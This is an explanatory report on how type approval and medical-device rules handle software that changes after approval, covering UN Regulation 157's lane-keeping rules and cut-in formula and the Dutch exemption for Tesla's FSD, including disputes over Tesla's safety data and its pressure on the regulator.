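# How regulators adapted type approval to software that changes after approval, and what this means for certifying frontier AI models

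## What type approval certifies, and why changing software strains it

Type approval is the official certification, before sale, that a representative sample of a product meets a set of rules. The certificate covers every copy the maker builds to the same specification, so an authority can test a handful of cars and allow a million to be sold. Governments use it mainly for vehicles and their parts. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for complete vehicles or components.

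Type approval was developed for hardware such as brakes, lamps and tyres. Car makers have since added software that steers and brakes, and makers of medical devices have added trained AI models that read scans. Both kinds of software acquire functions that rule-makers did not foresee, and both change after approval. Regulators in both fields have had to adapt, and their experience is one of the few working precedents for certifying general-purpose AI models.

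### From application to withdrawal

Two texts govern most vehicle approvals in Europe. One is a UN agreement concluded in Geneva in 1958. Its current text, Revision 3, took effect on 14 September 2017, according to the *1958 Agreement* page of GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making. The other is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. Their procedures are similar enough to describe together.

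A manufacturer applies to a single approval authority with a folder of drawings, data and descriptions that identify the type. In the EU it must also declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for that type, which stops it from taking a failed design to a more lenient country. The authority can demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms, along with enough documentation to understand them.

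A technical service, a laboratory designated by the authority, then tests vehicles that represent the type. Under the agreement (United Nations, 2016), the authority should pick the variant likely to perform worst and record its reasons. Where an EU test procedure gives a range of values, the laboratory may choose any value within it, so a manufacturer gains little by tuning the vehicle to one expected test point. The authority also looks at the factory, and grants approval only if the manufacturer has procedures that keep production in line with the sample.

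After the authority issues its certificate, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds. The authority continues to take samples at the manufacturer's premises at least once every three years, unless a specific rule sets another interval.

Both texts allow for change. The manufacturer must report any change in the recorded particulars without delay, and the authority decides how to handle it. If the type still complies and no test needs repeating, the authority makes a "revision", which amounts to new pages in the file. If the change requires further tests, the authority issues an "extension" and an updated certificate. A change too large for an extension needs a new approval. Extensions are routine enough that the last two digits of a UN approval number show how many have been issued.

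An authority can withdraw an approval when production no longer matches the approved type. An EU approval also lapses if the type cannot meet new mandatory requirements, or if the approval is found to be based on falsified test results.

All of this assumes that every product matches the one approved. Under the UN definition of type approval, the manufacturer certifies that each product was made "to be identical with the approved product". Sampling works for a part such as a brake disc because a disc cast in March behaves like one cast in June, and the design of neither changes after sale. The EU certificate of conformity likewise covers the vehicle as built, attesting that it matches the approved type and complies with the rules in force at the time of manufacture.

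### Recognition across borders

Countries that apply a UN regulation must accept each other's approvals under it "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". They may keep their own national rules, but a UN approval counts as an alternative way of meeting them. The EU system builds on this mutual recognition by letting a manufacturer combine separate EU or UN approvals for systems and components into an approval for the whole vehicle.

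The arrangement spares manufacturers from repeating tests in every market. Only the country that granted an approval can amend it, so other countries rely on that country's authority to judge whether an altered product is still the one it approved. A country that finds a vehicle does not match its approved type must report this to the issuing authority. If the fault concerns a technical requirement, the manufacturer has three months to correct it, with a possible extension of up to three more, before the issuing country must withdraw the approval temporarily or permanently. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime.

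### Self-certification, and the medical routes

The United States does not use type approval for vehicles. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable federal safety standards, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's vehicle safety regulator. They must by law exercise "reasonable care" in doing so, and face civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation. After certification, NHTSA's compliance office tests new vehicles at random, according to the agency's *OVSC Mission* statement.

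Self-certification depends just as much on copies being alike, since a randomly chosen test car has to represent the rest. The two systems differ in when a public body checks the vehicle. An American manufacturer can change its driving software without asking anyone first, provided the vehicle still meets the standards, whereas a European one may have to go back to its approval authority. As a result, the software can differ between the two markets. RDW warns that European vehicles run different software versions from American ones, and that people should not compare the two versions of Tesla's driver assistance system as though they were the same product.

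The United States does require medical devices that carry more than slight risk to be authorised before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo review is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no such predecessor, and a device that passes can serve as the point of comparison for later ones. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, and the maker must supply scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

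The EU leaves much of the equivalent work to notified bodies, independent organisations that national governments designate to assess devices and their makers' quality systems. Makers of the lowest-risk devices mostly declare their own conformity. None of these medical routes is strictly type approval, because the examiner judges a device against its intended use (the stated medical purpose, patients and users) and there is often no fixed test to pass. But they too assume that the device in clinical use matches the one documented in its file.

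### Three strains that people often confuse

Discussions of AI and product approval tend to combine three problems that are better treated separately, because solving one can leave the others unsolved.

**A new function has no rule.** For example, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving only in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Part of the delay is due to the technology, but the procedure also takes time. A new UN regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the countries present and voting, followed by a six-month wait during which more than a fifth of the parties can block it. Countries can proceed one function at a time, as they did with UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping,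 or grant exemptions for new technology.

European authorities must refuse approval to a type that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every applicable rule. This lets them block a dangerous new design, but it doesn't give them a test for approving a safe one.

In the United States, the same gap appears later. Where no standard applies to a function, the manufacturer can sell it without certifying it. Even where a standard does apply, a sufficiently unusual vehicle can carry a valid self-certification that the regulator cannot check by its usual method. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the official test procedures govern the agency's own testing, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles that can undergo them.

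An approved product can change even when the rules fit it perfectly. Revisions and extensions to the approval cope with hardware changes, which mostly affect vehicles built afterward, but a software update reaches vehicles already on the road. Sampling a factory every three years suits products that change more slowly. So does the EU's periodic review of passenger-car approvals, which falls due seven years after the last update to the file and need not involve new tests.

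Software updates can also introduce a different kind of fault. Production checks look for copies that differ from the sample, but a bad update makes every copy faulty in the same way. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, cites Philip Koopman and William Widen in warning that a software update could produce a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which a statistical model of independent failures would be unlikely to predict.

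**A learned system's behaviour does not follow from its specification.** A conventional driver assistance system has separate stages for sensing, planning and acting, and engineers can write limits into each. Newer "end-to-end" systems replace those stages with one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into steering and braking signals. Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), give two reasons in *ADAS L2 developments* why such a system may fall short of UN Regulation No. 171, the rule for driver assistance. Its developers sometimes cannot make it keep to specific limits, and traditional tests rely on the system behaving the same way each time, which it may not do.

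Japan raised related concerns at a UN working group in October 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed limited visibility into the system's decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

European authorities already have legal access to the code, but that does not solve this problem. As the ITF observes, even an expert who can inspect an algorithm may be unable to explain its decisions. The ITF adds that machine-learning systems may respond differently to the same sensor inputs. That is probably too strong for many trained networks, which compute the same output from exactly the same input. But test drivers face much the same difficulty, because they cannot reproduce a street scene exactly.

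Worst-case testing is weakened most, because nobody has a list of the conditions that are hardest for a learned driving model. Engineers know roughly what is hard on a brake, such as heat, load and a wet surface, but a learned model's worst case may be an arrangement of shadows and traffic cones that looks harmless to a person. Regulators have no agreed substitute. Britain's Department for Transport (DfT) wrote in its submission *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but that there is no UN framework for assessing AI within a safety-critical system.

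The strains can occur separately. If engineers patch a braking routine they wrote line by line, the software changes, but they can still read what it does. A trained model that reads scans is opaque even if it never changes. End-to-end driving software that gains new functions through updates has all three problems at once, which may be why people treat them as one.

### Locked models, batch updates and learning in service

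How far a product departs from its approved sample depends on where and when its model learns. A locked model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed in use until the maker releases a new version. Makers commonly update in batches. They collect data, retrain and test the model on their own computers, and then release a new locked version. A system that learns in service changes its own parameters during use, without a new release. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory would gradually come to differ, and the tested sample would no longer represent either of them.

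When a fleet sends driving data back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer may well train its next release on those data, but the learning takes place in a data centre and reaches the car as an ordinary update. Many people assume, probably in part because of this data collection, that approved cars and devices already retrain themselves while in use. The ITF report encourages that assumption by describing the AI code in automated vehicles as "neither stable nor fixed" and warning that the code may rewrite itself after certification and so invalidate the certificate, but it names no approved vehicle whose code does this.

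The official texts leave little room for AI systems that keep changing after approval. In June 2024 the UN forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. These recommendations are not binding. Manufacturers are required to report changes, but whether a shift in a model's parameters counts as a change depends on what the approval file records. A manufacturer whose cars retrained themselves daily would have to report daily, or argue that the file had never described the model in enough detail for the change to matter.

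The records of UN meetings fit this reading. In 2021 a participant in the working party on automated vehicles named continuous learning in individual vehicles as an issue that regulators still had to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing a manufacturer's AI processes to avoid re-approving model updates, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. RDW describes approved systems in terms of software versions, and Gouweleeuw and Mostert list the assessment of software updates among the tasks that follow an approval with exemptions. Both suggest that RDW assesses software release by release. NHTSA does not issue approvals, so it has neither authorised nor refused cars that learn in service.

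For medical devices, the closest thing to advance permission for software changes is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. A plan might cover a change that the software makes by itself, if the maker has specified that change beforehand. This is still much narrower than allowing a device to learn from its patients without preset limits. EU device law likewise requires makers to take substantial changes back to the notified body.

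Some authority may have approved a narrow self-adjusting function. Outsiders cannot easily check, because European approval files circulate among authorities over a secure exchange. But neither the rules nor the approvals described here support the belief that systems are routinely retrained in use.

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They raise the same questions because they show abilities that no rule anticipated, their developers change them after release, and nobody can derive their behaviour from their design. They are also harder to sample, because people use them for almost anything, and so their operating conditions and intended use are too broad to define what an examiner should test.

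## Automated lane keeping: writing a rule for one function at a time

Regulators first dealt with automated driving by writing a rule for each function as it arrived. The clearest example is UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment. For years it permitted continuous automatic steering only at parking speeds, up to 10 km/h. When car makers wanted to sell systems that did more, the countries at the UN's vehicle forum amended the regulation to allow automatic steering in lettered categories, each with its own limits and tests. Category A covers slow manoeuvres such as parking, Category B1 covers helping the driver stay in the lane, and Category C covers a single lane change commanded by the driver. A steering function that fits none of the categories cannot be approved under the regulation, however well it performs.

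BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, helped adapt the regulation. It lists lane guidance and assisted lane changes among the functions that have since reached the market. The driver has to supervise all of them. The UN group on automatic steering worked out separate requirements for systems that let the driver stop supervising. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group limited its work to passenger cars at first to meet its deadline.

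The result was UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). The forum adopted it on 24 June 2020 by 42 votes to none, with one abstention (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions*, 2020). It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it.

### What the regulation permits

The original text of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, limits automated lane keeping to passenger cars, to speeds of up to 60 km/h, and to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The car must stay in its lane even when it swerves to avoid something. In practice, the first version covered motorway traffic jams.

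Within those limits the system does all the driving, and the driver can do other things, such as watch a film on the car's built-in screen, if national traffic law allows it. Several of the requirements are numerical. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front, and its forward sensors must reach at least 46 m.

Much of the amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how the system hands control back to the driver. When the system meets something it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before getting there. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

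The warning has to escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least ten seconds after the first request before doing so, unless there is a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Under the original rules the car had to stop in its own lane, which could leave it standing in motorway traffic.

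The sequence depends on a driver who can respond, so the system has to check that one is available. It demands a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the previous 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and it demands a takeover after at most 15 seconds of warning.

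A data recorder logs each time the system switches on or off, requests a takeover, brakes in an emergency or detects a collision. Each entry records the time to within a second and the software in use. After a crash, investigators can use the log to establish whether the person or the system was driving.

Numerical limits and track tests cannot cover everything a car meets on a motorway, so Annex 4 adds an audit. The manufacturer must give the authority access to its hazard analysis and test results, and show that the system poses no more risk than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority spot-checks particular hazards, assessing whether the manufacturer's argument about them is sound and whether the car matches the documented design. UN Regulation No. 185, the broader rule on automated driving from June 2026, greatly expands this kind of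 audit.

Two provisions in the annex affect software that changes. A manufacturer must declare any automated driving function present in the car at production, even a disabled one, and the function must satisfy the annex before anyone uses it. This prevents manufacturers from installing a disabled function and switching it on later without an assessment. A manufacturer must also document its data processing if it uses "continuous learning algorithms". The drafters seem to have thought that cars might one day learn in service, but the annex requires only documentation, with no test for such learning.

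### The cut-in rule, worked through

The most exact requirement concerns a slower car that moves in ahead from the next lane. Germany explained the reasons for a cut-in rule to the UN working party in February 2020, when delegates were still discussing the terms of the formula, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). The rule obliges the system to avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

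Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars. TTC, the time to collision, is the gap between them divided by v, or the time until contact if neither changes speed. Under the text, TTC is measured when the intruding car's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The requirement applies only if the intruding car holds a steady speed lower than the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the car reaches the line.

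The formula uses ordinary braking arithmetic. A car that brakes at constant deceleration a to eliminate a speed difference v gets v²/2a closer to the car ahead. Dividing that distance by v gives a time, v/2a. The regulation sets a at 6 m/s², which is hard braking but less than a good car can manage on a dry road. The extra 0.35 seconds presumably allows time for the system to react and the brakes to build up pressure.

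Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the intruder at 30 km/h, so the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The braking term is 8.33 / 12 = 0.69 seconds, and adding 0.35 gives 1.04 seconds, which at that speed is a gap of 8.7 m. If the intruder crosses the line 9 m ahead, a collision counts as a failure. At 8 m, the formula does not require the car to avoid a collision, but the system still may not stop responding or switch itself off.

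| Speed difference | Shortest time to collision the system must handle | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

A laboratory can stage this on a track with a dummy car and little other equipment, and laboratories in two countries should reach the same verdict, as mutual recognition requires.

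But the formula leaves out many cases. It doesn't cover a car that cuts in and then brakes, because that car has not held its speed, or one that cuts in too quickly to be visible for 0.72 seconds. In cases like these, the regulation instead compares the system with a human driver.

### The simulated driver

Where no specific number applies, the system must reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex defines this driver as a simulation whose behaviour a computer can calculate.

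The simulated driver ignores a neighbouring car that drifts no more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. If the car drifts further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². The driver counts a cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is below two seconds. If this driver would avoid a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too.

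The original text cited Japanese research for most of these values, including driving-simulator data for the 0.4 seconds. The amended text gives the same values without sources. They are guidance that authorities may choose not to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) reports that Russia's delegate asked in September 2020 whether the regulation needed that appendix.

The simulated driver reacts more slowly than the machine is required to. If a car 1.9 m wide drifts out of a 3.5 m lane at 1 m/s, its tyre reaches the measuring line roughly 0.7 seconds after the simulated driver first notices the drift. The driver's total delay is 1.15 seconds, so he starts braking about 0.4 seconds after the tyre crosses the line. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the driver needs a time to collision of about 1.2 or 1.3 seconds to avoid a crash, compared with 1.04 seconds for the machine. If the car drifts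 at 1.5 m/s instead, the driver needs about 1.5 seconds.

Simulations support the same conclusion. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) ran several driver models through a large set of artificial cut-ins. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation's simulated driver crashed in 25% of them, and a car that followed only the cut-in formula crashed in 15%. At higher speeds, the figures were 27% and 21%. These percentages depend on which cut-ins the researchers chose to simulate, so they can't be used to estimate crash rates on real roads.

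Amendments in 2022 added a second simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat. In the same simulations, it crashed in 6% of cases at low speed and 12% at high speed. The regulation now has two benchmarks for a competent and careful driver, and in the low-speed simulations one crashed more than four times as often as the other.

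Neither simulated driver matches real ones especially well. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each scene on a computer, removed the driver's braking, and let each simulated driver take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

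The first simulated driver reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them and crashed in three. All three crashes involved a car moving sideways fairly fast, the situation in which a fixed reaction time does the most harm. The second simulated driver avoided every crash, but its median reaction came 0.7 seconds before the human's, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

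The sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash, which makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters less than it seems, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, and two-thirds of the drivers they studied were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were closer to average, or somewhat worse than average, than to competent and careful. The first benchmark performed worse than they did, although a benchmark for careful driving ought to perform better.

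An authority that relies on the first simulated driver may excuse a crash that an ordinary attentive person would have avoided, while one that relies on the second may fail a system for a crash that no person could have prevented.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

Debate over the limits began before the UN adopted them. In February 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the international carmakers' association OICA wanted cars to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk or emergency manoeuvre, and the United Kingdom agreed. The UN forum left lane changes out of the first version.

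In September 2020, three months after adoption and four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h and to allow lane changes. Eleven delegations, including China, France and the European Commission, broadly supported the proposals. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals and referred to the work priorities the forum had already set.

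A special group took over the drafting and hoped to finish by September 2021. The French delegate supported the work but warned that the group had not discussed some basic technical matters, such as tyres, which differ in grip and which owners replace during a car's life. The forum adopted the amendments in June 2022, and they took effect on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The whole process took a little over 27 months.

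The higher maximum speed came with conditions. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic. To drive at 130 km/h, it must have forward sensors with a range of at least 150 m.

In an ordinary lane change, the system must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3 m/s². If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system must still assume that one is approaching from the edge of sensor range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. FEMA's *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), a statement from a motorcyclists' federation, called for motorcycle safety to be the top priority in these manoeuvres.

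When the permitted speed was raised, some numerical requirements were replaced with less specific ones. The original rule required the car, in a defined test, to avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it at any speed at which the system could operate. The amended rule keeps that requirement up to 60 km/h. Above that, the system need only have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The table of following distances also stops at 60 km/h, above which the car must keep the minimum distance set by national law. Approval of the wider function therefore depended more on the audit.

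Later changes have been small. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements to the amended text, which the forum considered between March 2023 and June 2025. Most tidy up wording, but the fourth limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

### The cars, and whether the rule held them back

Few cars with automated lane keeping reached the market. The first was Honda's Legend saloon, which Japan's transport ministry approved under Japanese law in November 2020, before the UN regulation was in force. Honda leased out a batch of 100 in 2021. The system worked in motorway traffic jams at up to about 50 km/h.

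In December 2021, the German authority granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval under the UN regulation itself, for a system called Drive Pilot. It ran at up to 60 km/h, the legal maximum at the time, as the technology site Basic Tutorials noted. The authority approved a 95 km/h version in December 2024. BMW began offering its system on the 7 Series in March 2024, also limited to 60 km/h.

These dates only partly support the usual complaint that narrow rules lag behind technology. The 60 km/h ceiling may well have limited Mercedes in 2022. But BMW launched at 60 km/h more than a year after the ceiling rose to 130, and Mercedes took nearly two years to win approval for 95. From 2023 onwards, the main constraint was something other than the regulation's speed limit, most likely the difficulty and cost of building a car that could meet the conditions attached to higher speeds.

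Critics also argue that exact rules invite manufacturers to design to the test, and there is some support for this. Alms and colleagues concluded that even a simple real system could exceed some of the regulation's requirements, though they could not tell whether the drafters had intended that. A manufacturer that aimed only to pass could build a system that performs well below what its technology allows.

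Here too the laboratory chooses the test values, and the pass mark applies to any combination within the system's declared limits, which guards against tuning the car to known test values. But a manufacturer can still tune the car to the formula. A system that coped with every steady-speed cut-in but did badly when the other car braked would satisfy the numerical rule. Auditors would have to catch this, and the benchmark available to them for such cases is the simulated driver that Olleja and colleagues found inadequate.

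Even so, an advantage of exact rules is that outsiders can show them to be wrong. Researchers with no access to any manufacturer's files could program the simulated driver, run it against real near-crashes and publish its failures. Nobody could have done that with a bare requirement to be acceptably safe. On balance, the cut-in formula looks like a good rule, and the weakness is in the human benchmark, which has to cover everything the formula does not.

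The formula works because a gap, a speed difference and a short period of visibility are enough to describe a cut-in. Most driving involves more than a few such variables. The lane-keeping regulation does not cover a car that steers itself through city streets under a driver's supervision, and the old steering categories do not fit it either. UN Regulation No. 171, the driver assistance rule in force since September 2024, covers only part of what such a car does.

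## Exemptions for technology the rules do not cover: Tesla in Europe

A manufacturer whose product conflicts with European rules can wait for the UN forum to change them or ask for an exemption. Tesla requested one for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways, country roads and city streets. The driver must keep watching the road but may take both hands off the wheel. The Netherlands approved the system on 10 April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries now allow it. EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on allowing it across the bloc.

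### How an exemption works

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation is for "new technologies or new concepts" that are incompatible with an existing rule. Together with Article 40, it sets out five steps.

1. The manufacturer applies to one national approval authority. It must explain why its technology conflicts with the rule, and supply test results proving that the product is at least as safe as the rule would have made it.
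2. The authority may issue a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send the supporting file to the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Other member states may accept the provisional approval for their own territory. They need only tell the issuing authority in writing, and the text does not require them to run any tests.
4. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in a committee called the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The decision passes if 55% of the states (15 of the 27) vote for it and they represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
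5. If the Commission authorises the approval, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rule immediately. Where the obstacle is a UN regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment in Geneva.

An authorised approval lasts at least 36 months. The Commission may attach restrictions, such as a cap on the number of vehicles, but must lift them once the rule has changed. If the rule has not changed, the country that issued the provisional approval can ask for an extension.

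If the Commission refuses, the issuing authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Cars built under it before then can still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. That makes sense for a car with an unusual headlamp, which is hard to replace across a whole fleet. But the article doesn't specify whether a manufacturer must switch off a software function in cars already on the road, which Tesla could do remotely.

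It is also unclear what would happen if the vote were inconclusive. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Under the regulation, however, approvals are revoked after the Commission decides to refuse authorization. If the committee reached no majority either way, the Commission could not adopt its draft, and the provisional approvals would probably stand until it tried again.

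### What Regulation No. 171 allowed

Tesla's obstacle was UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). It was meant to cover driver assistance systems that went beyond the lettered steering categories of Regulation No. 79, and it is much less exact than the lane-keeping rule. A system must meet requirements worded "shall" in every test. It may sometimes miss those worded "shall aim to", because circumstances can prevent it from meeting them, and an authority checks those worded "shall be designed to" by examining the design. The authority audits the manufacturer's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer then monitors the system in use.

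The regulation accepts that a system may not manage to follow every country's traffic rules, and relies heavily on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop.

The drafters acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement in their introduction, which warns that the better a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it, and that monitoring equipment cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. The introduction also says manufacturers should not market these systems with terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

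GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted a first series of amendments that added provisions for manoeuvres the system starts by itself and for skipping the request to put hands on the wheel. But Reuters reported in August 2026 that hands-free systems were still confined to highways, the same kind of road to which the lane-keeping rule is limited.

FSD fell outside the rule mainly because it combined hands-off driving with manoeuvres it initiated itself on ordinary streets. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road-safety group, indicates that this combination appears to exceed even a second series of amendments that UN delegates had drafted by spring 2026. Norway's delegate already thought that draft might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving,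 according to GlobalAutoRegs. RDW's officials acknowledged that an end-to-end system may also fail to keep to the rule's specific limits.

Ford obtained an Article 39 exemption before Tesla for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, as RDW notes. Tesla applied to extend hands-off driving to roads with junctions, pedestrians and cyclists.

### The Dutch review

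RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD to data from Tesla's newest models without it. RDW says it checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

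Most of those 1.8 million km presumably came from Tesla's test fleet, since 3,000 hours of driving at an average of 60 km/h covers only 180,000 km. European owners could not use FSD before the approval, so the drivers were probably test drivers, who may supervise a car more carefully than owners do.

Under Article 39, a product must be at least as safe as the rule would have made it, but no regulation states how much safety comes from requiring a driver to hold the wheel. RDW therefore had to choose something else to compare against. Recent Teslas that comply with European rules are a sensible choice because they have the same bodywork, brakes and crash protection. However, RDW has not published the results. It says it cannot always disclose the substance because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval.

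RDW softened its public verdict. In April, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate in June, it wrote that FSD was "at least as safe as" the others, which is closer to the legal test. RDW credited driver monitoring both times and did not claim in either statement that the car itself drives better than other cars.

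RDW also made mandatory reports monthly instead of annual for the time being. In its June explanation, it said nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car. RDW did not say what counts as relevant, and fatal crashes are so rare that 24 million km of driving reveals little about them.

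### Tesla's safety figures

In October 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), the version in Claims Journal, describes an "evidence dashboard" that Tesla said it had shared with EU regulators in April. The dashboard compared FSD cars driven by Tesla's professional engineering drivers with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe.

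The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates meaningfully. So Tesla counted behaviours it used as proxies for crashes, including honking, infrequent use of the indicators, abrupt acceleration or braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering.

Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the method for Reuters. They considered honking and indicator use poor measures of crash risk. They said hard braking is a better measure, but its relation to crash rates is not well established. The indicator measure also seems likely to favor a computer, which can signal every time without being better at avoiding a cyclist. All seven said the study provided no evidence for Tesla's central claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

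These criticisms may not apply to the Dutch decision. Tesla distributed the studies widely after the Netherlands had approved the system, and RDW's 1.8 million km is a larger sample than the one the researchers described. RDW did not comment on Tesla's European data, so it is unclear how much the two sets of evidence overlap. But the objection about professional drivers probably applies to both.

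An earlier dispute concerned American figures. In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given Swedish and Dutch regulators safety statistics that independent researchers regarded as misleading marketing. Tesla had compared FSD crashes that set off an airbag with a national rate that included minor crashes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). It had also compared its cars with an American fleet whose average age is over 12 years. Either comparison would make FSD look safer than it is.

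RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

### Pressure on the regulator

The emails also show how Tesla tried to limit the review itself. Lambert (2026) summarised them in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, for the electric vehicle news site Electrek. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", and that the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it met that date.

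In Europe, manufacturers pay the approval authority for its work. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 invoice from RDW for five months of work. It said it would withhold payment until RDW gave an hourly account of every employee's time, and it also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, someone at RDW asked Tesla for ideas on how RDW could change or scale back its work.

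Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to witness the tests. RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not "question the quality and process for OTA's."

Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and said the conciliatory tone raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails but told Reuters that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the work.

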